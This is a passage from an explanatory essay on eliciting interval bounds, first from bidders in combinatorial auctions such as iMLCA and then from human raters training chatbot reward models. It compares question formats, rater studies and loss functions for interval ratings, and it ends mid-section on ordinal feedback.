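### From tighter bounds to an outcome

Because item prices may be inaccurate, the bounds may not determine the allocation by the end of the second phase. In the third phase, the convergence phase, the auctioneer stops using prices and asks bidders to tighten their bounds on particular bundles. The auctioneer chooses these bundles from the allocation that is best at the lower bounds and from its strongest alternative. Bidders must narrow each interval to a set percentage of its upper bound. The limit starts at 0.5%, or $1 million for a bundle with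 an upper bound of $200 million, and halves every round.

This phase ends when the guaranteed share reaches 100% and the total gap between the bounds on the winning bundles is at most 0.5% of their total upper bound. When Lubin and colleagues used ICE's second activity rule in this phase instead, the largest auctions took an average of 496 rounds rather than 122, and bidders ended with narrower intervals.

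In the fourth phase, the auctioneer chooses the allocation with the highest total lower bound. Each winner pays the loss its presence causes the other bidders, which is the most they could have had without it minus what they get with it. The auctioneer calculates both amounts from lower bounds, so a bidder whose lower bounds are correct never pays more than its bundle is worth.

The guarantee covers only bundles that bidders have reported. An allocation can be provably the best one possible with those bundles and still be worse than one using bundles the auctioneer never asked about. Interval ratings have the same limit, since bounds on the answers that raters have seen can't rule out a better answer that nobody has rated.

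### What the simulations found

Lubin and colleagues compared iMLCA with MLCA and with the combinatorial clock auction, which governments have used to sell radio spectrum. In a clock auction, the auctioneer announces item prices and each bidder names the bundle it would buy. Prices rise on items that too many bidders want until no item is over-demanded, and bidders then have one chance to submit values for further bundles. The largest test used 50 simulated auctions modelled on Canada's sale of 98 spectrum licences, with 10 bidders in each:

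| | Efficiency | Revenue | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| iMLCA (intervals) | 96.2% | 23.8% | 122 |
| MLCA (exact values) | 96.4% | 40.5% | 114 |
| Combinatorial clock auction | 94.2% | 30.0% | 142 |

Efficiency is the total value of the final allocation, and both efficiency and revenue are given as percentages of the greatest possible total value. The difference in efficiency between intervals and exact values could easily be due to chance. Since exact values did no better, the missing 4% probably came from bundles that the auctioneer never asked about. In two sets of smaller auctions with 18 items, iMLCA and MLCA again matched each other, at 100% in one set and 99.6% in the other. The clock auction did just as well there, partly because some bidders cared about so few bundles that they could report them all.

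In the 98-item auctions, the average interval width was 55% of the upper bound after the first phase and still 41% at the end. An interval of that final width might run from 59 to 100. Of the final intervals, 19% were less than 10% wide and 37% were more than 50% wide, but the bounds on the winning bundles were almost exact.

These uneven widths explain the low revenue. Suppose every true value in the two-item example is the midpoint of its final interval. With exact values, bidder 1 wins A and pays 7 − 5.5 = 1.5, because bidder 2 gets 5.5 from B but would have got 7 from the pair. Bidder 2 likewise pays 10.5 − 7.5 = 3, for a total of 4.5. In iMLCA the bidders would tighten the bounds on the winning bundles almost to 7.5 and 5.5, but the lower bounds on the pair might still be 9 and 6. Bidder 1 would then pay only 6 − 5.5 = 0.5 and bidder 2 only 9 − 7.5 = 1.5, for a total of 2. The allocation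 is the same, but the auctioneer collects less because it underestimates what each bidder would have got from the pair.

Lubin and colleagues consider this acceptable for spectrum sales, where governments mainly want an efficient allocation. An auctioneer who cared more about revenue could ask bidders to tighten the bounds that determine payments, which would take more work.

It is less clear how much work the intervals saved. Each bidder in the 98-item auctions gave bounds on up to 500 bundles and tightened bounds about 970 times, including repeated changes to the same bundle. By Hudson and Sandholm's square-root formula, an interval 41% wide takes about 55% of the work of tightening both bounds completely. That would still save a lot of work, but this estimate ignores the effort of returning to the same bundle several times. Lubin and colleagues note that width is only one measure of effort,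 and that narrowing a small interval may be harder than narrowing a large one.

The more serious limitation is that every simulated interval contained the true value, as in Hudson and Sandholm's experiments. The program placed the bounds at random distances on either side of that value and never let a bidder tighten a bound past it. The simulated bidders also used their exact values to decide which bundle was most profitable. A real bidder with bounds of 8 to 14 for X and 6 to 10 for Y may not know which is better until it has estimated their values more precisely, and it could get the answer wrong.

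Lubin and colleagues call for laboratory experiments on how bidders perceive iMLCA, but nobody seems to have published one. Lubin, Juda and colleagues mention in their acknowledgements that students in an economics class took part in a trial of ICE, but they give no results. The closest experiments concern simpler auctions. *Bidding behavior given point and interval values in a second-price auction* (Banerjee and Shogren, 2014) found that bidders who had an interval of values and could bid an interval did so sincerely. Bidders who had a single value but had to state an interval gave one centred on that value. *Bidding Behaviour in Second-Price and Random Nth-Price Auctions with Interval Private Values* (Banerjee, Chakrabarti and Datta, 2023) found that participants mostly bid intervals, although risk-averse people preferred single figures.

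This is mildly encouraging for interval ratings, but neither experiment tested whether people can keep tightening bounds on many bundles without making mistakes. Some people also turned a single value into an interval. A rater with one number in mind may do the same if a form requires an interval, and a developer could mistake the added width for uncertainty.

### Asking what a bidder would buy

Recent auction research has improved the mix of questions more than the precision of the answers. *Prices, Bids, Values* (Soumalias, Heiss and colleagues, 2025) combines value queries with demand queries, in which the auctioneer quotes item prices and the bidder names the bundle it would buy. The paper's auction, MLHCA, starts with 40 demand queries, then switches to value queries, and does not use iMLCA's intervals.

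Demand queries are useful early on, when the auctioneer doesn't yet know which bundles a bidder cares about, because they let the bidder point to a good bundle instead of having to value random ones they may not want. However, the answer shows only that the chosen bundle is worth at least its price and is at least as profitable as the alternatives. Soumalias and colleagues prove that in some auctions no number of demand queries can guarantee much more than half the greatest possible value. In one of their examples, demand queries alone achieve at most 55% of that value, but adding a single value query afterwards raises this to 100%.

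They also trained models of a bidder's values on 60 answers. A model trained on 40 demand answers and 20 value answers accounted for 84% of the variation in value across random bundles, compared with 73% for value answers alone and 24% for demand answers alone. But when they ignored any error that was the same for every bundle, the demand-only model accounted for 83%. It had learned how bundles compared with each other but not their absolute values, as happens when a reward model learns only from pairwise comparisons.

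In simulations of the 98-item auction with 100 queries per bidder, MLHCA lost 4.8% of the greatest possible value. The best earlier auctions lost 6.9% using only demand queries and 7.8% using only value queries. iMLCA's loss of 3.8% isn't directly comparable, because its bidders reported on up to 500 bundles. Starting with value queries instead of demand queries increased the loss by up to 5 percentage points across the simulated settings.

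*Fast Iterative Combinatorial Auctions via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a program in advance to choose the next prices based on the bidders' total demand, which avoids a slow calculation in every round. The training uses a fixed rule for how bidders respond, so it also leaves open how people would behave.

Soumalias and colleagues found that combining the two types of question can make the allocation less efficient. Suppose bidder 1 values an item at 100 and has chosen it at a price of 10. The auctioneer knows only that the item is worth at least 10 to bidder 1. If a value query then shows that it is worth exactly 20 to bidder 2, the auctioneer will give it to bidder 2 and lose 80% of the possible value. In the 98-item simulations, efficiency fell by 7.3 percentage points when the value queries began. Asking each bidder first about the bundle they were already due to win eliminated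 the drop.

A developer who chose chatbot answers by their lower bounds could make the same mistake. An answer that a rater had checked carefully and rated between 7 and 7.5 would beat one she had only skimmed and rated between 6 and 10, even if the second answer was really a 9.

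## Which bounded questions to put to raters

A developer can bound an answer's reward without asking for an interval. "Is this at least a 7?" gives a bound on one answer, and "is A better than B?" gives a bound on the difference between two. These are the main formats, with r(A) standing for the reward of answer A on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Format | Example wording | Example reply | What the reply implies |
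|---|---|---|---|
| Interval rating | "What are the lowest and highest scores this answer could deserve?" | "7 and 9" | 7 ≤ r(A) ≤ 9 |
| Threshold question | "Is this answer at least a 7?" | "Yes" | r(A) ≥ 7 |
| Bounded difference | "By how many points is A better than B, at least and at most?" | "1 to 3" | 1 ≤ r(A) − r(B) ≤ 3 |
| Graded comparison | "Is A much better than B, slightly better, or about the same?" | "Slightly better" | c < r(A) − r(B) ≤ d, for cut-offs c and d that the developer has to set or estimate |
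| Tie option | "Are A and B about equal?" | "Yes" | −c ≤ r(A) − r(B) ≤ c |
| "Cannot say" option | Added to any of the other questions | "Cannot say" | Nothing |
| Partial ranking | "Sort these answers into groups, from best to worst" | A in a higher group than B | r(A) ≥ r(B) |

Raters make mistakes, so in training a developer would normally treat these constraints as evidence and not as hard limits.

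Questions that ask for an interval need especially careful wording. A rater might put an answer between 5 and 9 because she is unsure how good it is, or because she knows it would be a 9 for a doctor and a 5 for a worried parent. Ellerby, Wagner and Broomell (2020) point out in *Capturing Richer Information* that people use intervals both for uncertainty about one value and for a real range of values. Some researchers want the range, as in *Measuring the variability of personality traits with interval responses* (Kloft, Snijder and Heck, 2024), which asked people to mark how much their own behaviour varies. But the constraint in the table makes sense only if the answer has a single reward that the rater is unsure about, so the developer should specify who the answer is for.

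### What separate intervals lose

Suppose two replies to the question about medicines make the same claim about dosage, which the rater hasn't checked. Reply A also has a warning that reply B lacks. She thinks A deserves a 9 and B an 8 if the claim is right, and a 7 and a 6 if it is wrong. She therefore puts A between 7 and 9 and B between 6 and 8. She is sure that A is one point better, but the developer can conclude only that

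7 − 8 ≤ r(A) − r(B) ≤ 9 − 6

which means A could be anything from 1 point worse to 3 points better. A single comparison would settle the order. If the developer asked for tighter intervals instead, the rater would have to check the dosage claim, which makes no difference to which reply is better. ICE avoids a similar problem by counting anything that two trades have in common at the same value in both. A developer can't do that here, because the intervals don't show how much of the uncertainty the two replies share.

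Comparisons have the opposite weakness, since they don't show how good either response is. Learning that A is better than B narrows neither interval, because A could still be a 7 and B a 6, or A a 9 and B an 8. The comparison therefore doesn't help a developer decide whether A is good enough to show to users.

Bounds on individual answers and bounds on the differences between them are more useful together. If the rater says that A is better than B by 1 to 2 points, and later raises A's lower bound to 8.5, then B must be worth at least 6.5, and nobody has to ask her about B. Bounded differences link the bounds on different answers much as free disposal links the bounds on different bundles in an auction, except that the rater has to supply each link herself.

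A partial ranking supplies many comparisons at once. A rater who sorts five answers into a best one, two middling ones and two poor ones has ordered eight of the ten possible pairs, and hasn't had to guess about the other two. But one misplaced answer can put up to four pairs in the wrong order. Like a plain comparison, a ranking doesn't show how large the differences between answers are.

### Threshold questions and gambles

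*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) uses threshold questions to learn rewards for planning problems. Each question asks whether the reward for taking a given action in a given situation is at least b, where b lies between the current bounds. Either answer tightens a bound. If b is always the midpoint, three answers narrow a range of 0 to 10 to a width of 1.25.

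They argue that people find it easier to answer yes or no than to give a number. This is surely true when the threshold is far from the rater's own estimate. A rater who would say "between 7 and 9" can easily confirm that an answer is at least a 5. If she is asked whether it is at least an 8, she has to guess, and her guess looks the same in the data as a confident reply.

It is also unclear what a rating of 8 means. Regan and Boutilier note that a threshold question can be recast as a standard gamble, a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery that is used in decision analysis. Instead of asking whether an answer is at least a 7, the developer would ask whether the rater would rather give the user this answer for certain, or take a 70% chance of giving the best answer on the scale and a 30% chance of giving the worst. With the best at 10 and the worst at 0, the lottery is worth 0.7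 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. If the rater prefers the certain answer, its reward is at least 7.

This gives the number a meaning only if the rater judges lotteries by their average reward. Someone who dislikes risk will choose the certain answer too often and so overrate it. The scores also depend heavily on the choice of worst answer. If that answer recommends a fatal dose, hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of it, so almost every ordinary answer would score above 9.9.

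Later researchers objected that threshold questions can be hard to answer. *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* builds on an alternative that Weng and Zanuttini proposed in 2013. They start from a known order of rewards, such as r1 < r2 < r3, and ask a person to compare collections of them. One question is whether getting r1 and r3 is at least as good as getting r2 twice. For a chatbot, the question would be whether it is better for one user to get a poor answer and another an excellent one, or for both to get a fair one.

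Each reply adds a constraint. Suppose the lowest reward is 0 and the highest is 1. If a person prefers the mixed pair, then r1 + r3 ≥ 2 × r2, so r2 is at most one half. A gamble with even odds would give the developer the same bound. The comparison question contains no number, but the rater still has to weigh a gain for one user against a loss for another, which seems to be the hard part. The two papers disagree about how difficult threshold questions are, and neither measures the difficulty.

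Some evidence comes from video labelling. For *SoliReward* (2025), Lian, Zhong and colleagues had five annotators mark single AI-generated videos as pass or fail on a specific criterion and also compare videos in pairs. The annotators agreed on 77% of the pass-or-fail judgements and 55% of the comparisons. The gap remained after a correction for chance agreement, with scores of 0.49 and 0.35 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Lian and colleagues attribute the lower agreement on comparisons to pairs of similar quality, which force annotators to break ties arbitrarily.

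This is consistent with Shah and colleagues' finding that comparing is easier than scoring, because their participants had to produce numbers. A pass mark question has a single, well-defined threshold. It is hard to answer only for items near that threshold, whereas a comparison is hard whenever two items are close in quality, even if both are excellent. Pass marks also work across prompts, since any video that passes should rank above any that fails. But they don't distinguish a 7 from a 10 when both pass.

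### Asking how much better one answer is

Before chatbots, robotics researchers tried to get more out of each comparison. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, showed people two robot movements and a slider running from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. If ψ is the slider's position, between −1 and 1, their model of a perfectly consistent user is:

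r(P) − r(Q) = ψ × α × δ, for positions short of either end

Here δ is the largest difference in reward between any two movements, and α is the fraction of δ at which the user pushes the slider all the way. Suppose δ is 10. If a user's α is 0.7, the halfway position means a difference of 3.5 and the end means at least 7. If α is 1, halfway means 5. The robot therefore has to estimate each user's α along with their preferences.

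In 284 simulated runs of a driving task, the slider beat a three-option question ("A", "B" or "about equal"). After 20 carefully chosen questions, the match between learned and true preferences was 0.86 with the slider and 0.77 without it, where 1 is perfect. Wilde and colleagues then asked 18 people, and later another 14, to teach a robot arm how to serve a drink. Ten slider answers predicted a person's later answers better than ten three-option answers did. (The later answers also came from the slider, which may have helped.)

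Participants found the slider slightly harder to use and no more expressive, and they didn't rate the robot's final behaviour significantly higher. Better predictions may not have changed which movement came out best, just as a bidder in an auction can tighten a bound that can't affect the allocation.

Wilde and colleagues' slider gives a single value, but a form could use a slider with two handles, one for each end of a range. *The Dirichlet Dual Response Model* describes such a slider for survey questions. The developer could use it to collect bounded differences.

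A graded comparison is a coarser way to get the same information, because the developer chooses the ranges and the rater only picks one. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared chatbot answers written with and without access to their personal information. They could mark either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or mark the two "about the same". Ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer again in 74% of the 46 cases they had first marked "much better" and 59% of the 29 they had marked "slightly better". The gap is in the expected direction, but with so few cases it could be due to chance. The researchers trusted it enough to test their models only on the "much better" pairs, which left 291 of the 673 judgements that expressed a preference.

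Discarding weak preferences loses useful evidence. A rating of "slightly better" that might become "about the same" next week is still good evidence that the difference is small. A developer could keep that evidence by recording the rating as a range, perhaps from half a point worse to two points better.

A finer scale is worth having only if the developer uses the extra detail. In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, with answers on an 11-point scale. They used some participants' answers to predict the distribution of the others' answers, either by simple averaging or with a trained model. When the answers were reduced to yes or no, the model barely improved on averaging. It needed 44% fewer people to match averaging on a five-point scale, and 54% fewer on the 11-point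 scale.

Their explanation applies directly to threshold questions. Averaging estimates the share of people who would answer 3 or less by counting only whether each person did, so it treats a 4 and an 11 the same, whereas a trained model can learn that they imply different things about other people. However, Kagrecha and colleagues derived the coarser answers from the 11-point ones, so they did not test whether people give coarse answers faster or more reliably.

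### Ties and missing opinions

A rater who chooses "about the same" places two rewards close together, while one who chooses "cannot say" places no limit on either. If a form leaves out "cannot say", a rater with no idea will probably choose "about the same", and the developer will train the reward model to score the two answers equally.

A form with neither option has a worse problem, because raters who have no preference must invent one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer survey questions without holding any opinion, and that this is common on the value-laden questions that matter most for AI. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from two datasets of human feedback, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points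 out of 100. Removing these raters did more than reduce noise, because their inconsistency was biased in particular directions rather than random.

A "cannot say" button would catch some of these answers, but a person who knows a little would still have to choose between hiding her doubts and withholding what she knows, as Ellerby and colleagues point out. An interval lets her express both. A narrow interval around 5 means she thinks the answer is mediocre, one from 0 to 10 means she has no idea, and one from 4 to 10 means she can at least rule out that the answer is very bad.

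Ties also need a definition, because one rater may call two answers equal if they differ by up to half a point, and another if they differ by up to two points. Lian and colleagues consider such limits difficult to standardise. A bounded difference avoids this problem because the rater states the limits herself.

### Reading strength from response time

Developers may be able to learn how strong a preference is without asking anything extra. People tend to decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, model this with a drift-diffusion process, in which noisy evidence builds up until it reaches a boundary and the person chooses. If v is the difference in reward and b is the amount of evidence the person requires, then:

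P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(2 × b × v)

A developer can learn only the product of b and v from choices alone. Suppose one group of raters has b = 1 and v = 1, and another has b = 2 and v = 0.5. Both groups choose A 88% of the time, though A's lead is half as large for the second group. But the second group takes four times as long on average, so a developer who had recorded the times could tell the groups apart.

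Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 choices that 98 people had made between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They tried to recover the participants' average preference without knowing who had made each choice. With 5,000 choices, the similarity between the estimate and the target, where 1 is a perfect match, was about 0.998 with response times and 0.994 without them. The improvement was small because the estimate without response times was already very close.

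Chatbot ratings would be a harder test. A rater may spend three minutes on a comparison because the answers are long, she is checking a fact, or she has stepped away. The main results also assume that all raters require the same amount of evidence, so a careful rater could look like one with weak preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) reduces this problem by using the local ranking of response times instead of their absolute length. It improved reward models in tests that included language data, but it still needs testing in large-scale chatbot training. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model given only binary choices cannot always adapt to a new kind of rater, and shows that response times remove this limitation.

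Standard datasets of chatbot preferences do not yet include response times, although recording them would take almost no effort. Response times can't replace bounds, because a quick choice means the difference in value between two responses is probably large but doesn't guarantee a minimum difference. They could still help a developer decide which comparisons deserve a follow-up question about the size of the difference.

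### What each format costs the rater

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025), the broadest comparison of formats, used simulated feedback instead of raters. It tested six kinds of feedback in ten environments, mostly walking robots and driving: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections, scores for types of situation, and comparisons between such types. Other kinds of feedback often matched or beat comparisons, and the scores for types of situation did consistently well, even with added errors.

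This is a good reason not to assume that comparisons are best, but it is weak evidence about which format to use, because the program gave the learner about the same amount of each kind of feedback and added errors on a comparable scale. Real people take longer to answer some questions and make more mistakes on some, and these differences might easily change the ranking.

The available timings come mostly from surveys. *Slider versus Likert scales* reviews several online studies in which people took longer and skipped more questions with sliders than with a short row of options. Raters could instead give an interval using two numbered menus, which might well be faster than a slider.

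Ellerby and colleagues tested intervals with 40 people, who answered 63 questions by drawing an ellipse around part of a scale on a touchscreen. The whole task generally took 30 to 40 minutes, or roughly half a minute per question. Afterwards participants rated the format out of 5:

| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Easy to use | 4.18 |
| Unnecessarily complex | 2.05 |
| Communicated the desired response effectively | 4.35 |
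| Liked it overall | 4.53 |

The participants had no other format to compare it with, but *Do People Prefer to Give Interval-Valued or Point Estimates and Why?* (Ellerby and Wagner, 2021) later compared intervals with single points on a simple estimation task. Intervals got better ratings on all four measures. This is encouraging, since people might have resented giving two numbers. But people who enjoy drawing ellipses on a touchscreen for half an hour may find it tedious after a week of rating chatbots. None of these studies timed interval ratings of long answers, though a second number would add little to the total time if raters spend most of it reading.

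### Fixing the scale and choosing a format

Raters use the same scale differently, so a developer has to define what the scores mean before asking for bounds on them. Otherwise two raters can give narrow, honest intervals that conflict.

Asking for intervals doesn't reveal that people are interpreting a question differently. Ellerby and colleagues asked participants what a recycling rate of 10% would become if it increased by 50%. Some apparently took this to mean 15% and others 60%. Their intervals were not significantly wider than those for an unambiguous question about doubling the rate, so most people seem to have picked one meaning without noticing the other. Raters who each have their own idea of what a 7 means will probably overlook other meanings too.

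It would be better to give all raters the same sample answers for several points on the scale than to set each rater's worst answer to 0 and best to 10. Setting the endpoints separately only hides the disagreement, because one rater's worst answer may be much worse than another's. With shared samples, "Is this at least a 7?" becomes "Is this at least as good as the sample answer for 7?", which is as easy as a comparison but still gives a bound on the score. The samples should be for the same prompt or a very similar one, since medical advice is hard to compare with a poem.

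Developers who score accuracy and tone separately also need to ask raters some questions about complete answers. Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, found that most of the elicitation can use questions about a few features at a time, but that questions about whole outcomes are necessary to put the separate scores on one scale. Without them, developers can't tell how many points of tone are worth a point of accuracy.

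The scale must then stay fixed. If a developer finds a better answer than the sample for 10 and makes it the new 10, every earlier bound becomes wrong. Calling the new answer an 11 would be safer. Switching from a five-point scale to a slider causes similar trouble because equal steps on one don't correspond to equal steps on the other, as *Slider versus Likert scales* reports.

With the scale fixed, the choice of format depends on what the developer needs to know:

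- **Which of two answers is better:** a comparison, or a partial ranking if there are several answers to the same prompt.
- **Whether an answer is good enough to use:** a threshold question at the pass mark.
- **Whether a gain on one prompt is worth a loss on another:** a bounded difference for each prompt, or a graded comparison if raters have little time.
- **Which answers need a closer look:** an interval rating.

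A sensible order would be to ask for intervals first, since they show where the rater is unsure. Comparisons could then follow where two intervals overlap, and threshold questions where an interval crosses a pass mark. Raters should be able to answer "cannot say" to any question.

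## How to train a reward model on intervals

To train a reward model, a developer needs a loss, which is a formula that measures how poorly each prediction fits its rating. Training adjusts the model to minimize the total loss over all ratings. For a point rating of 8, a common choice is the squared error (r − 8)², where r is the reward the model predicts. An interval from 7 to 9 has no single obvious target. Each of the four losses below rests on a different assumption about what the rater meant by the interval.

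### Four losses for an interval

The simplest option is to replace the interval with its midpoint. If l is the lower bound and u the upper bound, then:

midpoint loss = (r − (l + u)/2)²

For the interval from 7 to 9, a prediction of 7.2 has a loss of (7.2 − 8)² = 0.64, and a prediction of 6 has a loss of 4. This loss assumes that the rater's best guess is in the middle of her interval and that all ratings are equally reliable. It handles very wide intervals badly. If a rater enters "0 to 10" because she has no idea, the loss trains the model to predict 5, just as it would if she had entered "4.9 to 5.1".

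There is a better argument for the midpoint than convenience. Pukdee, Ke and Gupta (2025), in *Learning from Interval Targets*, show that it is the cautious choice if errors cost their absolute size. The largest error a prediction could turn out to have is then

|r − (l + u)/2| + (u − l)/2

The second part is the same for every prediction, so the midpoint minimises the worst case. With squared errors, however, the worst case is the square of the whole expression. A wide interval then influences the prediction more than a narrow one, whereas a developer would want the opposite.

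The second loss is zero anywhere inside the interval and grows outside it:

zero-inside loss = (l − r)² if r is below l, (r − u)² if r is above u, and 0 otherwise

A prediction of 7.2 now has zero loss, and a prediction of 6 has a loss of 1. Lubin and colleagues use a version of this loss in iMLCA to predict bidders' values. Their learning method, support vector regression, normally gives zero loss to errors smaller than a fixed tolerance, and they replaced that tolerance with each bundle's bounds. Using this loss means assuming that the interval contains the right value, but not that any part of the interval is more likely than another. An interval from 0 to 10 has no effect on training, because every possible score is inside it.

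The third loss comes from statistics. Suppose the rater's judgement is the true reward plus a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If the true reward is r, the probability that her judgement falls between l and u is

P = Φ((u − r)/σ) − Φ((l − r)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The loss is −ln P, so predictions that make the interval improbable cost more. This is called the interval-censored likelihood, and standard software can already fit it. Stata's *intreg* command, for example, accepts exact values, intervals and values with only one known bound in the same dataset.

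With σ = 1, the interval from 7 to 9 has a probability of about 0.68 at a prediction of 8, 0.54 at 7.2 and 0.16 at 6. The three losses compare as follows:

| Loss | Interval 7 to 9, prediction 8 | Interval 7 to 9, prediction 7.2 | Interval 7 to 9, prediction 6 | Interval 0 to 10, prediction 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 0 | 0.64 | 4 | 9 |
| Zero-inside | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Interval-censored, σ = 1 | 0.38 | 0.61 | 1.85 | 0.02 |

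The loss values are comparable only within a row. The censored loss is a compromise between the other two, since it still pulls a prediction of 7.2 towards 8 but puts very little weight on the interval from 0 to 10. Its pull weakens as the interval widens. At a prediction of 6, the loss falls at a rate of 2 per point as the prediction rises if the rater gives almost exactly 8, 1.5 if she gives 7 to 9, and 0.8 if she gives 6 to 10.

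If a rater enters "0 to 10", the formula gives that interval a probability of only about 0.5 when the model predicts 10, so a rating with no information would push the model away from top scores. The developer can avoid this by treating 0 as no lower bound and 10 as no upper bound. "Between 7 and 10" then means "at least 7" and has probability Φ((r − 7)/σ). The same formula applies when a rater answers yes to "Is this at least a 7?"

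The developer also can't let σ vary freely during training. If every prediction is strictly inside its interval, reducing σ always improves the fit. At a prediction of 7.2, for instance, the probability rises from 0.54 to 0.98 when σ falls from 1 to 0.1. Training would keep reducing σ, and the loss would become an extreme form of the zero-inside loss, almost zero inside the interval and enormous outside it. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves that a closely related loss has the same problem and adds a penalty to prevent it. For interval ratings, the developer could instead estimate σ from how much raters' judgements change when they rate the same answer twice.

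The fourth loss applies to the difference between two answers that the same rater has judged. Let d = r(A) − r(B), and suppose she says that A is better by at least a and at most b points. Then:

bounded-difference loss = (a − d)² if d is below a, (d − b)² if d is above b, and 0 otherwise

If the rater has given only separate intervals, the developer can use them to calculate a and b, the bounds on the difference. If she put A at 7 to 9 and B at 2 to 4, A must be better by 3 to 7 points. Predictions of 6 for A and 1 for B incur no loss because their difference of 5 is in that range, even though each prediction is a point below its interval. This loss ignores her absolute scores and assumes only that the differences between them are meaningful. But if either interval is very wide, the pair provides little information. If B were at 0 to 10, the difference could be anything from −3 to 9, however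 precise she had been about A.

The censored likelihood also works for differences, with d replacing r, a replacing l, and b replacing u. An ordinary comparison is a special case in which "A is better" means the difference is at least 0, with no upper limit. If we use a logistic curve instead of a normal one, the formula for this case is exactly the Bradley–Terry model.

### When several reward functions fit equally well

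A reward model that satisfies every interval may still have the wrong rewards. Suppose a rater puts answer A between 7 and 9 and answer B between 6 and 8. One reward function gives them 9 and 6, and another gives them 7 and 8. Both have a zero-inside loss of zero. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 1, as in the earlier example of policy training, a chatbot trained with the first function chooses A 95% of the time, and one trained with the second chooses A 27% of the time.

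Economists call this partial identification, meaning that the data narrow the possible answers but can't single out one. *Inference on Regressions with Interval Data on a Regressor or Outcome* (Manski and Tamer, 2002) studies it using surveys that record people's income or wealth only as a range. The paper assumes nothing about where in each range the true value lies, and shows that the data then give only bounds on an average. More data makes the bounds more accurate but doesn't make them meet. If a thousand raters all put an answer between 7 and 9, their average judgement could still be anywhere from 7 to 9.

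The problem gets worse when a model has to generalise. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) covers fitting a straight line to interval data, where many lines may fit the same intervals. Suppose a reward model predicts an answer's score from the number of relevant warnings it contains. A rater puts an answer with no warnings between 5 and 7, and one with a single warning between 7 and 9. The first warning could add anything from 0 to 4 points. If the model is linear, an answer with two warnings could score anywhere from 7 to 13, a range three times as wide as either interval.

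Enough intervals can sometimes determine the right value. *Weakly Supervised Regression with Interval Targets* (2023) assumes that for every wrong value, some interval contains the true value but not the wrong one. If an answer's true value is 8 and three raters give 7 to 9, 8 to 10 and 6 to 8, only 8 lies in all three intervals. But Pukdee and colleagues point out that this assumption fails if every rater leaves a margin around the true value. If every interval extends at least half a point on either side of 8, no number of ratings can distinguish 8 from 8.4. Careful raters would probably leave such a margin.

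When several functions fit the data equally well, which one the network learns depends on factors such as its starting point and how smoothly its predictions vary. Smoothness can help tighten the rater's bounds. Suppose the developer knows that two similar answers can't differ by more than half a point. If the rater puts one between 7 and 9 and the other between 4 and 7.5, then the first can't be worth more than 8 and the second can't be worth less than 6.5. Free disposal tightens bounds in much the same way in an auction.

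Pukdee and colleagues prove an upper limit on the average error. If the right function is among those the network can represent, the limit has two main parts. One shrinks as the number of intervals grows. The other is the average width of the intervals after smoothness has narrowed them, and collecting more data does not remove it. They also tested the idea by turning exact values, such as house prices, into intervals. Networks that limited how quickly predictions could change had significantly lower errors on 14 of 18 datasets.

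However, chatbot developers should be wary of relying on smoothness. Changing "take two tablets" to "take twenty tablets" is a tiny edit that makes a good answer dangerous, and a network that is too smooth could not score the two versions differently enough.

In the same experiments, the zero-inside loss and methods built on it generally did best when the intervals had random widths and positions. Minimising the worst case, which amounts to using the midpoint, did best when the true value was near the middle of the interval. Banerjee and Shogren's bidders who had a single value in mind centred their intervals on it, which favours the midpoint. But if a rater thinks an answer is probably a 9, and a 5 if one claim turns out to be false, her best guess is not in the middle of her interval.

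### Raters who use the scale differently

Raters' points have no common unit, unlike bidders' money. Suppose a generous rater puts an answer between 7 and 9 and a strict one puts it between 4 and 6, even though they agree on how good it is. No prediction falls inside both intervals, and the zero-inside loss is lowest at 6.5, which is outside both.

The developer can correct for this by giving each rater an offset, a number fitted along with the rewards. The model compares each rater's interval with r plus her offset. If the generous rater's offset is 1.5 and the strict one's is −1.5, a reward of 6.5 becomes 8 for the first and 5 for the second, and both intervals fit. The offsets should average zero. Otherwise, training could add a point to every offset and subtract one from every reward without changing the fit.

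Offsets work only if the raters judge some of the same answers, or answers that the developer can link through other raters. If the strict rater sees only medical answers and nobody else sees any, the developer can't tell whether her low scores come from her strictness or from poor answers. The shared sample answers suggested earlier for fixing the scale would also help here.

A developer who trains on the differences between one rater's scores doesn't need to learn that rater's offset, because it cancels in the subtraction. Each difference has a wider interval than the original scores, so two intervals that are each 2 points wide give one that is 4 points wide. But if the developer uses every pair of the rater's answers, both methods accept the same reward functions, because a set of rewards satisfies all the differences exactly when some single offset would make it satisfy all the original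 intervals. Learning the offset is usually more practical, because 100 ratings produce 4,950 pairs.

Neither method helps if some raters use more of the scale than others. One may use the whole range from 0 to 10 while another rates everything between 4 and 7, so a 3-point difference means much more from the second rater than from the first. The developer could also learn a multiplier for each rater, but a multiplier is hard to estimate from a few wide intervals.

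### What researchers have tested

The closest experiments use graded comparisons, also called ordinal feedback. Developers have often collected such labels but discarded much of the detail. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) note in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that Meta's Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference, treated the top two as equal and dropped the others.

Their alternative was to turn each label into a probability z that A is better than B, and to train with

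loss = −z × ln sigmoid(d) − (1 − z) × ln sigmoid(−d)

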